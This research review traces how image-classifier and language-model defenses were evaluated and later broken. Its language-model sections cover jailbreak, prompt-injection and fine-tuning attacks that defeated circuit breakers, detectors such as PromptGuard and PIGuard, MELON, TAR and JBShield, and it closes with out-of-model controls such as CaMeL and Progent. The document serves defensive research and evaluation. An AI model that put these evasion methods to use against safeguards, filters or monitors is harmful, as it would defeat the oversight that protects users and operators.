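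Their work also exposed a bug in the PGD code of the four most popular attack libraries. The code returned the last picture it reached, even if an earlier one had already fooled the model. In the original test of *k*-winners-take-all, the attack had found and thrown away successes for 23% of the pictures. Pintor and colleagues fixed this and the other faults they had detected, and accuracy fell from 67% to 9%. Two indicators still signaled a problem. They were correct, because Tramèr's team had already brought accuracy below 1%. The quality of attack code still varies, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that ranks implementations so that testers can pick a good one.

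A triggered indicator doesn't mean that the defense is weak. None triggered on an ordinary model or an adversarially trained one, as they should not have. But on six well-regarded defended models, the indicator for attacks that fail even with no limit on pixel changes triggered for at least some of the ten pictures tested on each, and for all ten on one model. Pintor and colleagues called those evaluations unreliable, but they did not break the models. They also say that a defense may not be robust even if no indicator triggers.

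A more direct approach is to plant an adversarial example and check whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this one picture at a time. They keep all of the defended network except its last layer. They make slightly altered copies of the picture, some well inside the limit on pixel changes and at least one right at the limit. They then train a new last layer to put the inner copies in one class and the outer copies in another. The outer copies are adversarial examples by construction, so an attack that finds none is too weak to support any claim about the real model's robustness.

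One way to test an evaluation is to plant an adversarial example and check whether the attack finds it. This test flagged eleven of thirteen defenses with weak published evaluations. One was a 2021 defense called "Get Fooled for the Right Reason", which nobody had broken yet. Its authors' attack found a planted example only 4% of the time because a coding mistake let part of the network keep changing during the attack. Fixing the mistake and running the attack for more steps reduced the defense's accuracy from about 60% to 1% or less.

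In one of the two evaluations that wrongly passed the test, the defenders' attack pushed pictures away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this because its modified model makes no mistakes. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. The test also needs adapting for networks with an unusual last layer. For four defenses, the improved attack that broke the defense still failed the test. A failing score is a good reason to doubt a claim of robustness, but it doesn't cast doubt on a break, because the attack has already found adversarial examples.

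A more recent defense, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, shows why such a test is useful. It classifies noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. It withstood AutoAttack, a standard automated set of attacks. When an attacker with no pixel limit pushed a blank image toward "cat", cat-like features appeared, which suggested that the slope was sound. But Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the original attack passed the planted-example test only 60% of the time. While building their own attack, they replaced the rule for combining predictions with a plain average, averaged over the randomness, and used more steps and a different loss. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

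Defenders now run some of these checks themselves. *DRIFT* (2025) measured the size of its gradients and compared them with the actual change in loss over a short distance. The two agreed, which rules out slopes that are zero or wrong. However, the longest distance tested was 0.01, with color values presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack that changes every value of a typical ImageNet input by 4/255 moves the input a straight-line distance of about 6. A slope can be accurate over the first distance and misleading over the second, as with *k*-winners-take-all. *Keep It Real* (2025) uses a more demanding check, which replaces the defense's gradient with random noise and runs the attack again. If the attack does just as well, the gradient gave it no useful information.

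No single test procedure yet covers every kind of system, according to *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review. Language models are the hardest case. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, and *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people still find better attacks on these models than gradient methods do. When an image defense survives a gradient attack but falls to a black-box attack, the result suggests gradient masking. The same result is normal for language models, so it reveals little about masking there.

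### Do authors have a reason to look?

Carlini thinks incentives are part of the problem. Someone who has spent six months building a defense has little reason to attack it seriously, because success would leave them with a negative result they can't publish. He doesn't think anyone evaluates a defense badly on purpose, but good attacks take time and nobody requires them. He also blames the difficulty of the work and a shortage of qualified reviewers, and he complains that conferences tend to reject defenses that make modest claims under a restricted threat model.

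Most authors did try to break their own defenses, as Carlini reports, and some went to great lengths. "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" tested its detector with an attack that added together four separate objectives, and it is hard to see that effort as an attempt to avoid bad news. But Tramèr and colleagues thought it unlikely that any search could satisfy all four objectives at once, and they found that the defenders' PGD code had left out the sign operation. A much simpler attack reduced the defense's accuracy to zero.

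Still, incentives can affect when authors stop, even if they do start.

When an attack fails, either the defense is strong or the attack is weak, and the defense's author would much prefer the first explanation. The ensemble-diversity paper stopped its attacks after only ten steps. Pintor and colleagues ran a hundred, which takes little more computation, and reduced the defense's accuracy to zero. The PixelDefend paper dismissed an attack on the full system as too difficult and computationally demanding, but the identity trick made it practical. An author who badly wanted to find a flaw would probably have gone further in both cases.

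The difficulty of testing explains other cases better. The researchers who re-tested DiffPure had not built it, yet *ADBM* still found their attack incomplete. Attackers can also make mistakes, as when the first version of Zhang and colleagues' attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere had a bug that let it change pictures by up to ten times the permitted amount, which made the defense look weaker than it was. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's authors, found the bug. This is only one case, but it fits a milder version of Carlini's argument, that people on both sides look hardest for the errors that hurt them.

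A selection effect also contributes, regardless of anyone's motives. Imagine 100 defenses that don't work. Half the teams test carefully and find the flaw 90% of the time, and the other half test poorly and find it 20% of the time. If teams publish only when they find no flaw, 5 careful teams and 40 careless ones will publish, so almost nine in ten published failures will come from careless teams. The real proportions are unknown, because nobody counts the defenses that their authors broke and abandoned. But we can't use the thirteen failures of 2020 to estimate how often authors' own tests work, because a test that worked would usually have kept the defense out of the sample.

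Few researchers re-examine a defense once it has passed its authors' tests. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that researchers were posting one paper re-evaluating existing defenses for every ten proposing new ones.

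## How long language-model defenses lasted

For language-model defenses, the main breaks with known dates run from July 2024 to May 2026. One large study accounts for many of them, as one did for image classifiers, but more research groups have broken language-model defenses.

### Circuit breakers

In June 2024, Zou and colleagues published circuit breakers, a defense that trains a language model so that its internal processing is disrupted when it begins to form a harmful answer. Another team broke the defense a month later.

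A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Someone typing a prompt can only choose tokens, but an embedding-space attack changes the numbers directly, so the attacker can follow a gradient, much as when attacking a model that takes images. Zou and colleagues tested a defense called circuit breakers against an embedding-space attack with no limit on the size of the changes, and reported that the attack succeeded 15.7% of the time on a defended Mistral model and 9.6% of the time on a defended Llama 3 model.

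An attack without limits should succeed every time, so these low figures were a warning sign. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) made three simple changes to the original attack. A different optimization method and a better starting point raised the success rate to 57.2% on one model and 51.7% on the other. The third change, checking twenty answers per request as the attack ran, raised it to 100% on both. The same attack succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers.

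To change embeddings, an attacker must run the model on their own computer, which requires its weights (the numbers set during training). Companies that keep their weights private let users send only ordinary inputs, so Schwinn and Geisler call this threat model unrealistically strong for proprietary models. It matters mainly for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The result still counts as a break because Zou and colleagues had claimed their defense would withstand this type of attack.

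It did not settle whether circuit breakers would stop an attacker who can only send the model text. Schwinn and Geisler mentioned that outside testers were already bypassing the defense with handwritten jailbreaks, and Rando and colleagues cite an August 2024 study of human jailbreaks as evidence against this family of defenses. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported a text attack that succeeded 100% of the time on HarmBench, a public set of forbidden requests. Circuit breakers therefore lasted one month against an attacker with the model's weights and at most sixteen months against one without them.

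### Eight defenses against prompt injection

In March 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues got past all eight defenses they tested in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. Three were detectors, four changed the input (for example, by warning the model about injections or by Prompt Sandwiching), and one was a model trained to ignore injections.

Zhan and colleagues used 100 simulated cases in which an assistant reads text that an attacker controls. The attacker wanted a harmful action, such as a payment, in half the cases and private data in the other half. The assistants ran on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, and the attacker had full access to the model and the defense. Handwritten injections succeeded 56% of the time on the undefended Vicuna assistant, and one defense cut that to 12%. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of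 the time against every defense on every assistant tested. A detector from the security company Protect AI caught 61% of the handwritten injections but 1% of the adaptive ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama.

These results show that the defenses don't stop a determined attacker, but not that they are useless. The main comparison with undefended assistants used only handwritten injections, so some defenses may still have made the adaptive attack harder. Zhan and colleagues also didn't measure how often each defense interfered with normal work.

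People had recommended several of the eight defenses online since 2022 or 2023. Zhan and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested such defenses with adaptive attacks, so their long survival is as weak a sign of robustness as that of the sparse Fourier defense for images.

### The Attacker Moves Second

The largest study of this kind is the October 2025 paper by Nasr and thirteen colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations. They broke twelve defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers.

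The study covered well-known defenses that used a wide range of techniques. The selection was not random, and it excluded defenses that fix an assistant's plan before it reads any untrusted data, because their design would have blocked the attacks in most of the test scenarios. (Progent, which also works outside the model, held attack success to 2.6% in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), though against a single weak attack.) The study therefore gives no failure rate for language-model defenses in general.

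All the attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how close it came to working, keeps the best attempts and revises them. Nasr and colleagues used four versions:

- Gradient attacks adapt the image methods to text. They remain unreliable on language models, and the team used them against only one defense.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding the ones that do well.
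- Search keeps a pool of promising attacks and has a language model rewrite them.
- Human attackers revise their own attempts by hand.

The team picked the attacks it thought most likely to work against each defense. None of the four approaches was new, and the 2020 study of image defenses had also used existing approaches.

#### The contest

The human attacks came from an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contest covered ten models and five defenses on AgentDojo tasks. Each defended challenge also had an undefended version, and participants did not know that some models might have a defense.

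At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 attempts. This comparison favors people, since up to several hundred worked on each scenario while the search had a single run. The best of the three people who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

In the contest, a larger share of attempts succeeded with PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, than without it on five of six models. The people and their effort differed between challenges, so this doesn't mean that PromptGuard helps attackers. With MELON, another defense, a smaller share of attempts succeeded on five of six models, and on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro the success rate fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. MELON probably made attacks harder, though people still produced 69 successful ones.

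#### Results by type of defense

Three of the twelve defenses only change the prompt. Two of them, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, did well in static tests but failed under adaptive search. Their best static result, a 1% attack success rate, came from Spotlighting and was due in large part to the underlying model, which its developers had already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, 28% of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against Spotlighting, compared with 30% with no defense. The third prompt defense, RPO, adds text optimized to block jailbreaks, and attacks against it succeeded up to 98% of the time.

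Three other defenses, circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model on examples of attacks. StruQ failed in every case tested, and the success rate of attacks on MetaSecAlign rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues compare this with the early history of adversarial training for images. Training on a fixed collection of attacks didn't protect image classifiers either, and they became meaningfully robust only when developers searched for new attacks throughout training, as Madry and colleagues did.

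Four defenses are filters, separate models meant to detect attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, search succeeded at least 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor. PIGuard was the most resistant filter. Search succeeded against it 71% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49% to 64% of the time with other underlying models.

PIGuard also cut the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. A filter that raises many false alarms will block some attacks along with legitimate work, so it isn't clear how much of PIGuard's advantage would remain if its developers tuned it to interfere less. The results also depended on the underlying model. On GPT-5 Mini, attacks succeeded 49% of the time with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting, which had barely helped Gemini. The results of the attack search varied a lot from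 run to run, so a difference this small means little.

The last two defenses rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. DataSentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and flags an injection if the model fails to repeat it. Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case and got the model to do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

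MELON runs the assistant twice, the second time with a dummy task in place of the user's request. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the instruction for it probably came from the untrusted text. On a Llama model, an attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95%. Keeping the design secret would have given only limited protection.

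### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it on harmful examples, and a small amount of fine-tuning is often enough to stop it from refusing harmful requests. Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that still work after such fine-tuning.

RepNoise (2024) pushes a model's internal representation of harmful material toward random noise. The RepNoise paper reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2024) introduced TAR, which trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. TAR is mainly meant to stop a model from regaining knowledge useful for making weapons, and the paper tested it against 28 attack variants.

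In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested both defenses in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The original RepNoise code presented the training examples in the same order every time, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, changed nothing else and ran the attack five times. At two of the three training speeds, the worst run left the model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

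Researchers retested TAR with a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%. They repeated three attacks from the TAR paper, which had reported that two recovered no knowledge and the third raised the score to about 45%. They ran each attack five times, and the best run of every attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. The published scores were within the range of the new runs, but they were misleading because an attacker can run an attack several times and keep the best result.

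The TAR paper had already reported that a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, because it trains only a small add-on to the model, largely defeated the safeguard. According to Qi and colleagues, the paper did not emphasize this result in its security claims. If that method falls within the threat model, TAR's lifespan was zero, because the paper that introduced the defense also reported the attack that broke it.

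Qi and colleagues also found that TAR's second version cut the model's score on school mathematics problems from 74.4% to 4.8% and that the model often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. They still think such safeguards can be useful if their developers make narrower claims. They compare such claims to certifying that a safe can resist an expert with common burglary tools for fifteen minutes.

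The two teams were in contact throughout. The TAR paper's acknowledgments include several of the researchers who later broke the defense, and they tested its newer version at the TAR team's request. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* both appeared at ICLR in April 2025, four months after the break. Readers needed both papers to get an accurate picture of the defense.

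Newer safeguards have had similar trouble. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveyed fifteen safeguards and tested six of them on four models by continuing the same harmful training for longer. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it started, though a safeguard could still help without preventing every increase. The results on Llama 3.1 are stronger evidence. At the fastest training speed, the defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. One safeguard, VAA, kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general abilities.

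The developer must choose a safeguard before release, and the attacker can then decide how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues compare their test to a check for image attacks, where doubling the number of steps should make no difference.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and SEAM against two known attacks that require no training. SEAM, a safeguard from *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's other abilities. The attacks raised success rates from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, though TAR held up better than SEAM. It is debatable whether this counts as a break, because both defenses were built to resist fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues reply that someone who has the weights would try the easier attacks first. They are right about what an attacker would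 do, but strictly the result exposes a gap in the threat model.

### JBShield and other re-tests in 2026

JBShield looks for two signals in a model's internal activity, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking, and flags a prompt only if both are strong. The original paper reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama 3 8B, even for adaptive attacks. In May 2026, *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reported attack success rates of 53.4% against the detector and 30.7% against the full defense, which also adjusts the model's internal activity. The attack weakened only one of the two signals, which is enough to evade a detector that requires both.

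The original authors may well have tried hard to break JBShield. When Derya and Sunar weakened the model's tendency to refuse without also targeting the detector, their success rate never exceeded 6.1%. They couldn't check what had gone wrong in the original test, because its authors had not described the attack in detail or released code for it. Derya and Sunar propose a replacement for JBShield that limited their own best attack to a 7% success rate. That figure deserves the same caution as any defense author's own test until somebody else attacks the replacement.

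Several other 2026 papers show how much a defense's success depends on the attacker's persistence. *PISmith* (2026) re-tested a smaller version of MetaSecAlign. Existing search attacks had average success rates of 11% to 21% on the first try, while an attacker trained by reinforcement learning averaged 87% on the first try and 100% within ten. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest defenses that relied on the model itself held for 247 to 277 rounds of attack and then collapsed. A 200-round test would have missed this. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) found that allowing ten attempts per request raised the attack success rate by 8 to 40 percentage points, depending on the defense and the model.

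*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reported lower attack success rates than Nasr and colleagues did. It attacked PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign on a small Qwen model and reached success rates of at most 50%. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because the models and attacks differ, but it shows that a single success rate is weak evidence of how well a defense works.

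Researchers occasionally publish attacks that break their own defenses. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) reported that one of his detectors caught 19 of 20 attacks, but caught none once the attacker knew how it worked.

Prompt injection was still unsolved in November 2026, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), whose strongest attacker used Gemini 4 Argon. The paper also reports that adaptive attacks are hard to compare because earlier researchers often released no reproducible code. One available automated attack broke only 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Defenders who test with code they can download may therefore face a much weaker attacker than the one that broke the previous defense.

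### The intervals compared

The table lists the main cases in order of publication. Percentages are attack success rates unless noted, and can be compared only within a row. Those for Spotlighting, the filters and MELON come from AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | Published | Earlier or static test | Measured in the break | Date of break | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching | Online guides, by 2023 | 21% | Over 50%; 95% in October 2025 | March 2025 | At least 14 months |
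| StruQ | Preprint, February 2024 | Not comparable | Every case tested | October 2025 | 20 months from preprint |
| Spotlighting | Preprint, March 2024 | 28% | 99% | October 2025 | 19 months from preprint |
| Protect AI detector | Model release, 2024 | 15% | Over 50%; 90% in October 2025 | March 2025 | 2 to 14 months from release |
| RepNoise | 2024 | Over 90% of harmful questions refused | Worst runs close to undefended model | December 2024 | Less than a year |
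| Circuit breakers | Preprint, June 2024; NeurIPS, December 2024 | 15.7% and 9.6% | 100% | July 2024 | 1 month from preprint; −5 months from conference |
| TAR | Preprint, August 2024; ICLR, April 2025 | Test score of 25% to 45% | Test score over 60% | December 2024 | 4 months from preprint; −4 months from conference |
| RPO | November 2024 or earlier | Not comparable | 98% | October 2025 | At least 11 months |
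| JBShield | 2025 | 0% | 53.4% (detector); 30.7% (full defense) | May 2026 | 4 to 16 months |
| MELON | Preprint, February 2025; ICML, July 2025 | 0% | 89% | October 2025 | 8 months from preprint; 3 months from conference |
| DataSentinel | Preprint, April 2025; IEEE symposium, May 2025 | Almost no attacks missed | Bypassed in every case | October 2025 | 6 months from preprint; 5 months from conference |
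| PromptGuard 2 | Model release, April 2025 | 26% | 94% | October 2025 | 6 months from release |
| SEAM | Preprint, May 2025 | 0% to 2% | 73% to 96% | May 2026 | 12 months from preprint, if the attack is in scope |
| MetaSecAlign | Preprint, July 2025 | 2% | 96% | October 2025 | 3 months from preprint |
| PIGuard | ACL, July 2025 | 0% | 71% | October 2025 | 3 months from conference |
| Model Armor | Commercial service | 28% | 90% | October 2025 | No fixed starting date |

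For the nine defenses with a known month of preprint or release, the median interval between release and break is six months. This median depends heavily on one study, by Nasr and colleagues, whose date counts as the break for six of the nine. Earlier breaks may also be missing from the table. For instance, Zhan and colleagues defeated plain delimiters around untrusted text, a simpler form of the idea behind Spotlighting, in March 2025.

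In this record, Spotlighting and StruQ went unbroken for more than a year and a half. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to poor testing. They consider evaluations of language-model defenses worse than those of image defenses a decade earlier, because most authors test only with static attacks.

The record for language-model defenses depends less on a few researchers than the record for image defenses does. Carlini co-wrote the Nasr and Qi studies, but other researchers re-tested circuit breakers, JBShield and the newer fine-tuning safeguards. Even so, nine of the sixteen dates come from a single paper.

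### Are these problems harder?

In their position paper at ICML 2026, Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacking and defending language models is making no real progress. They think the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the equivalent problem for image models, which is still unsolved.

In attacks on image classifiers, a computer can check whether the label is wrong and whether the change stays within the pixel limit. For language models, there is no formal definition of a harmful answer, and a jailbreak can be any text. Some inputs, such as a request to repeat something harmful that the user has just typed, produce harmful text without revealing a weakness, and researchers have no agreed rule for excluding them.

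Without a formula for harm, an attack program has no exact loss to increase, and a defender has little hope of proving that a method works. Defenders mostly train on known attacks. Safeguards against fine-tuning are even harder to test, because the attacker can change the model itself, which often has a thousand times more adjustable numbers than its input.

Language-model defenses are also hard to evaluate. Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and the judge can make mistakes or be fooled by an attack itself. A defense that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly and still miss every harmful answer that the judge misses. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so another team may be unable to repeat a test.

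These difficulties make it harder to measure how long a defense lasted. Model Armor has no fixed version to count from. Whether a 30.7% attack success rate means that JBShield failed is a matter of judgment, although it clearly refutes a reported 0%. But the argument applies less to prompt injection, as Rando and colleagues partly acknowledge. In that case, a program can check whether the assistant did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email.

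Rando and colleagues discuss several replies. Some researchers say the work only looks harder because the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. Others think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors, since a model only has to avoid ever producing certain content, whereas a classifier has to give the right label in each context. Rando and colleagues answer that people can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, which makes it very hard to check that a model never produces the forbidden content.

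The strongest reply is that newer models are measurably harder to attack, and figures from Nasr and colleagues support this. With no added defense, their search succeeded in every scenario on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a median of 13 attempts. On GPT-5 Mini it succeeded in 75% of scenarios, and the successful searches took a median of 58 attempts. In one contest challenge with no defense, people succeeded on 28.8% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash and on 0.5% or less against GPT-5 Mini.

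Rando and colleagues accept that average attacks may be getting harder, but they see little improvement against the best ones. Nasr and colleagues also expect that a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini. Defenses may still be improving. An attacker who needs 58 attempts still succeeds eventually, but the extra attempts cost money and give the company more chances to notice. The date of the first break doesn't capture this progress, so reports of a break would be more useful if they also included the number of attempts.

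For scientific work, Rando and colleagues recommend narrower problems with exact rules, like the limit on how much an attack can change an image's pixels. For example, a rule could allow only jailbreaks that add a prefix of fixed length. Researchers could then agree on what counts as an attack and compare defenses fairly, though they have not solved the problem for images after a decade of using the pixel limit.

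## Which defenses have lasted, and what the counts leave out

Two of the nine defenses in the ICLR 2018 study held up, and both were forms of adversarial training. Some defenses with a mathematical proof have also lasted, as have some controls that operate outside a language model. All of them have a measurable drawback, such as lower accuracy on ordinary pictures or fewer tasks completed by an assistant.

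### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

where

- θ stands for the model's parameters;
- *x*, *y* and *L* are the picture, its correct label and the loss, as in the PGD formula;
- δ is the change the attacker makes, and *S* is the set of permitted changes, such as all those within 8/255 per color value;
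- E is the average over all pictures.

The attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the defender looks for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average. In practice, the defender runs PGD on each batch of training pictures, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures. Each adjustment changes the model, so the defender computes new adversarial examples for the next batch.

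If the maximum loss over all permitted changes to a picture is low enough, none of those changes can fool the model, but PGD may not find that maximum. To see how much higher the loss might go, Mądry's team restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses were close together, with no extreme values, and the team conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

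That conjecture has held up well. In 2017, the team's CIFAR-10 model kept 45.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. RobustBench now lists a version of the model at 44.04%, less than two points lower.

The strength of the attack used in training matters greatly. Mądry and colleagues also trained models against the one-step attack at the same pixel limit, and those models had no robustness against PGD. Network size matters too. The very small networks they trained against PGD gave every picture the same label.

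Adversarial training survived the 2018 study largely because it doesn't hide the gradient. The defended model is an ordinary network with different parameters, so an attacker has no rounding, randomness or cleaning step to get around. Athalye and colleagues did fool it on many pictures, but Mądry's team had already reported in the original paper that such attacks often succeed. Mądry's team had also run every check for masked gradients that Athalye's team recommended. A claim of 46% robust accuracy also leaves much less room for overstatement than a claim of 80%.

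However, Athalye and colleagues noted that training against one kind of change, such as small changes to every pixel, gives only limited protection against other kinds.

### What robustness costs

The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and was still in first place in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). A modified version scores 75.28% under the standard attack, but RobustBench ranks it second because a better attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

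In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under the stricter limit of 4/255, beating the previous record by 11.4 points. They trained a model with a billion parameters on more than a billion images. To keep the computation manageable, they did most of the training on small images with a one-step attack, then finished with a short period on full-size images with a three-step attack.

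Robust models label unaltered pictures less accurately than undefended models, but the size of the gap depends on the comparison. The leading robust model on CIFAR-10 labels 93.68% correctly, about one point below RobustBench's undefended reference model, at 94.78%. The best undefended model in *VanillaBench* reaches 99.5%, so the robust leader makes more than twelve times as many mistakes as that model. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models in *VanillaBench* average 77.9% on unaltered pictures, 13 points below the best undefended model. Some of this gap comes from older or weaker network designs. Compared with undefended models of the same or a similar design, robust models score an average of 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet.

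The leading CIFAR-10 defense also needed a lot of computing to reach its good accuracy on ordinary pictures. Each training step takes about nine times as much computing as usual because the defender runs a ten-step attack first. Bartoldson and colleagues added 300 million synthetic pictures to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures.

They estimate that further scaling would bring robust accuracy to a plateau near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked pictures, because some of the changes had made the original label wrong. The limit of 8/255 is meant to rule out such changes but doesn't always, so a perfect score may be neither possible nor desirable.

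Even a much higher score might not stop a persistent attacker. Zhang and colleagues, who attacked commercial models in 2026, point out that if a model resists 95% of attempts, an attacker can try different pictures and check privately which ones work. If the attempts are independent, the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 tries.

### Certified defenses

A certified defense comes with a proof that changing a particular picture within a stated limit cannot alter the label the model gives it. An attack within that limit can succeed only if the proof or the code contains an error.

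Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, works with any classifier. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every color value in each copy, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the winning label gets a share *p* of the votes, and *p* is more than half, the label can't change as long as the attacker moves the picture by a straight-line distance of less than

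*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The proof works because a small move of the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily and the vote can't change much. In the worst case, a move of distance *d* lowers the winning share from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ), which reaches one half when *d* equals *R*.

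Suppose color values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and 90% of the noisy copies are classified as "cat". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so *R* is 0.32. A change of distance 0.16 could reduce the share of "cat" votes to 74% at worst, and only a change of at least 0.32 could reduce it to half. This holds for any attack algorithm, including ones not yet invented.

The guarantee is much weaker than one that covers the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value, though. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74. Within a radius of 0.32, an attacker can change them all by only about 1.5/255.

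Taking more votes doesn't close this gap. The defender has to estimate *p* from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Even if 100,000 out of 100,000 noisy copies were classified as "cat", the defender could be 99.9% confident only that *p* was at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95. More noise extends the radius but makes every picture harder to classify. The certificate also doesn't cover changes such as rotating the picture, which can alter its pixel values a lot, and it doesn't show that "cat" was the right label.

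Other methods prove robustness directly under the pixel limit. RobustBench includes one such model for CIFAR-10. Its proved robust accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. For the other models, the leaderboard gives only an upper bound. But the model with the proof labels 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, barely more than the original model of Mądry and colleagues gets right under attack.

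### Controls outside the model

Some defenses against prompt injection restrict what the model can do even if an attacker fools it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* compares this with how developers dealt with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. Developers solved that problem by setting the structure of the command before inserting the user's text. Filters that looked for malicious text hadn't solved it.

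CaMeL, a 2025 system, applies a similar idea to AI assistants. A model that receives only the user's request writes a plan as a program. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks this before each action. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a report to an address given in an email. Text hidden in the email can't add a step to the plan, but it could supply a false address. Because the software has recorded that the address came from an email, it can refuse to send the report or ask the user first.

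In its developers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended assistant. Its developers also showed that information can leak indirectly, for example when an attacker deliberately triggers an error.

Progent, also from 2025, checks each action against a set of rules, such as which tools the assistant may use for the current task. It can work with existing assistants without changing them. Progent reports cutting attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. However, a language model writes the rules and can loosen them during a task, so an attacker might manipulate that model into permitting a harmful action.

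The company LaunchSafe tried this in the 2026 retest, using a small Qwen model as the assistant and disguising each malicious action as a harmless step the user had already approved. The table shows average attack success over three runs.

| Tasks | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
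| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

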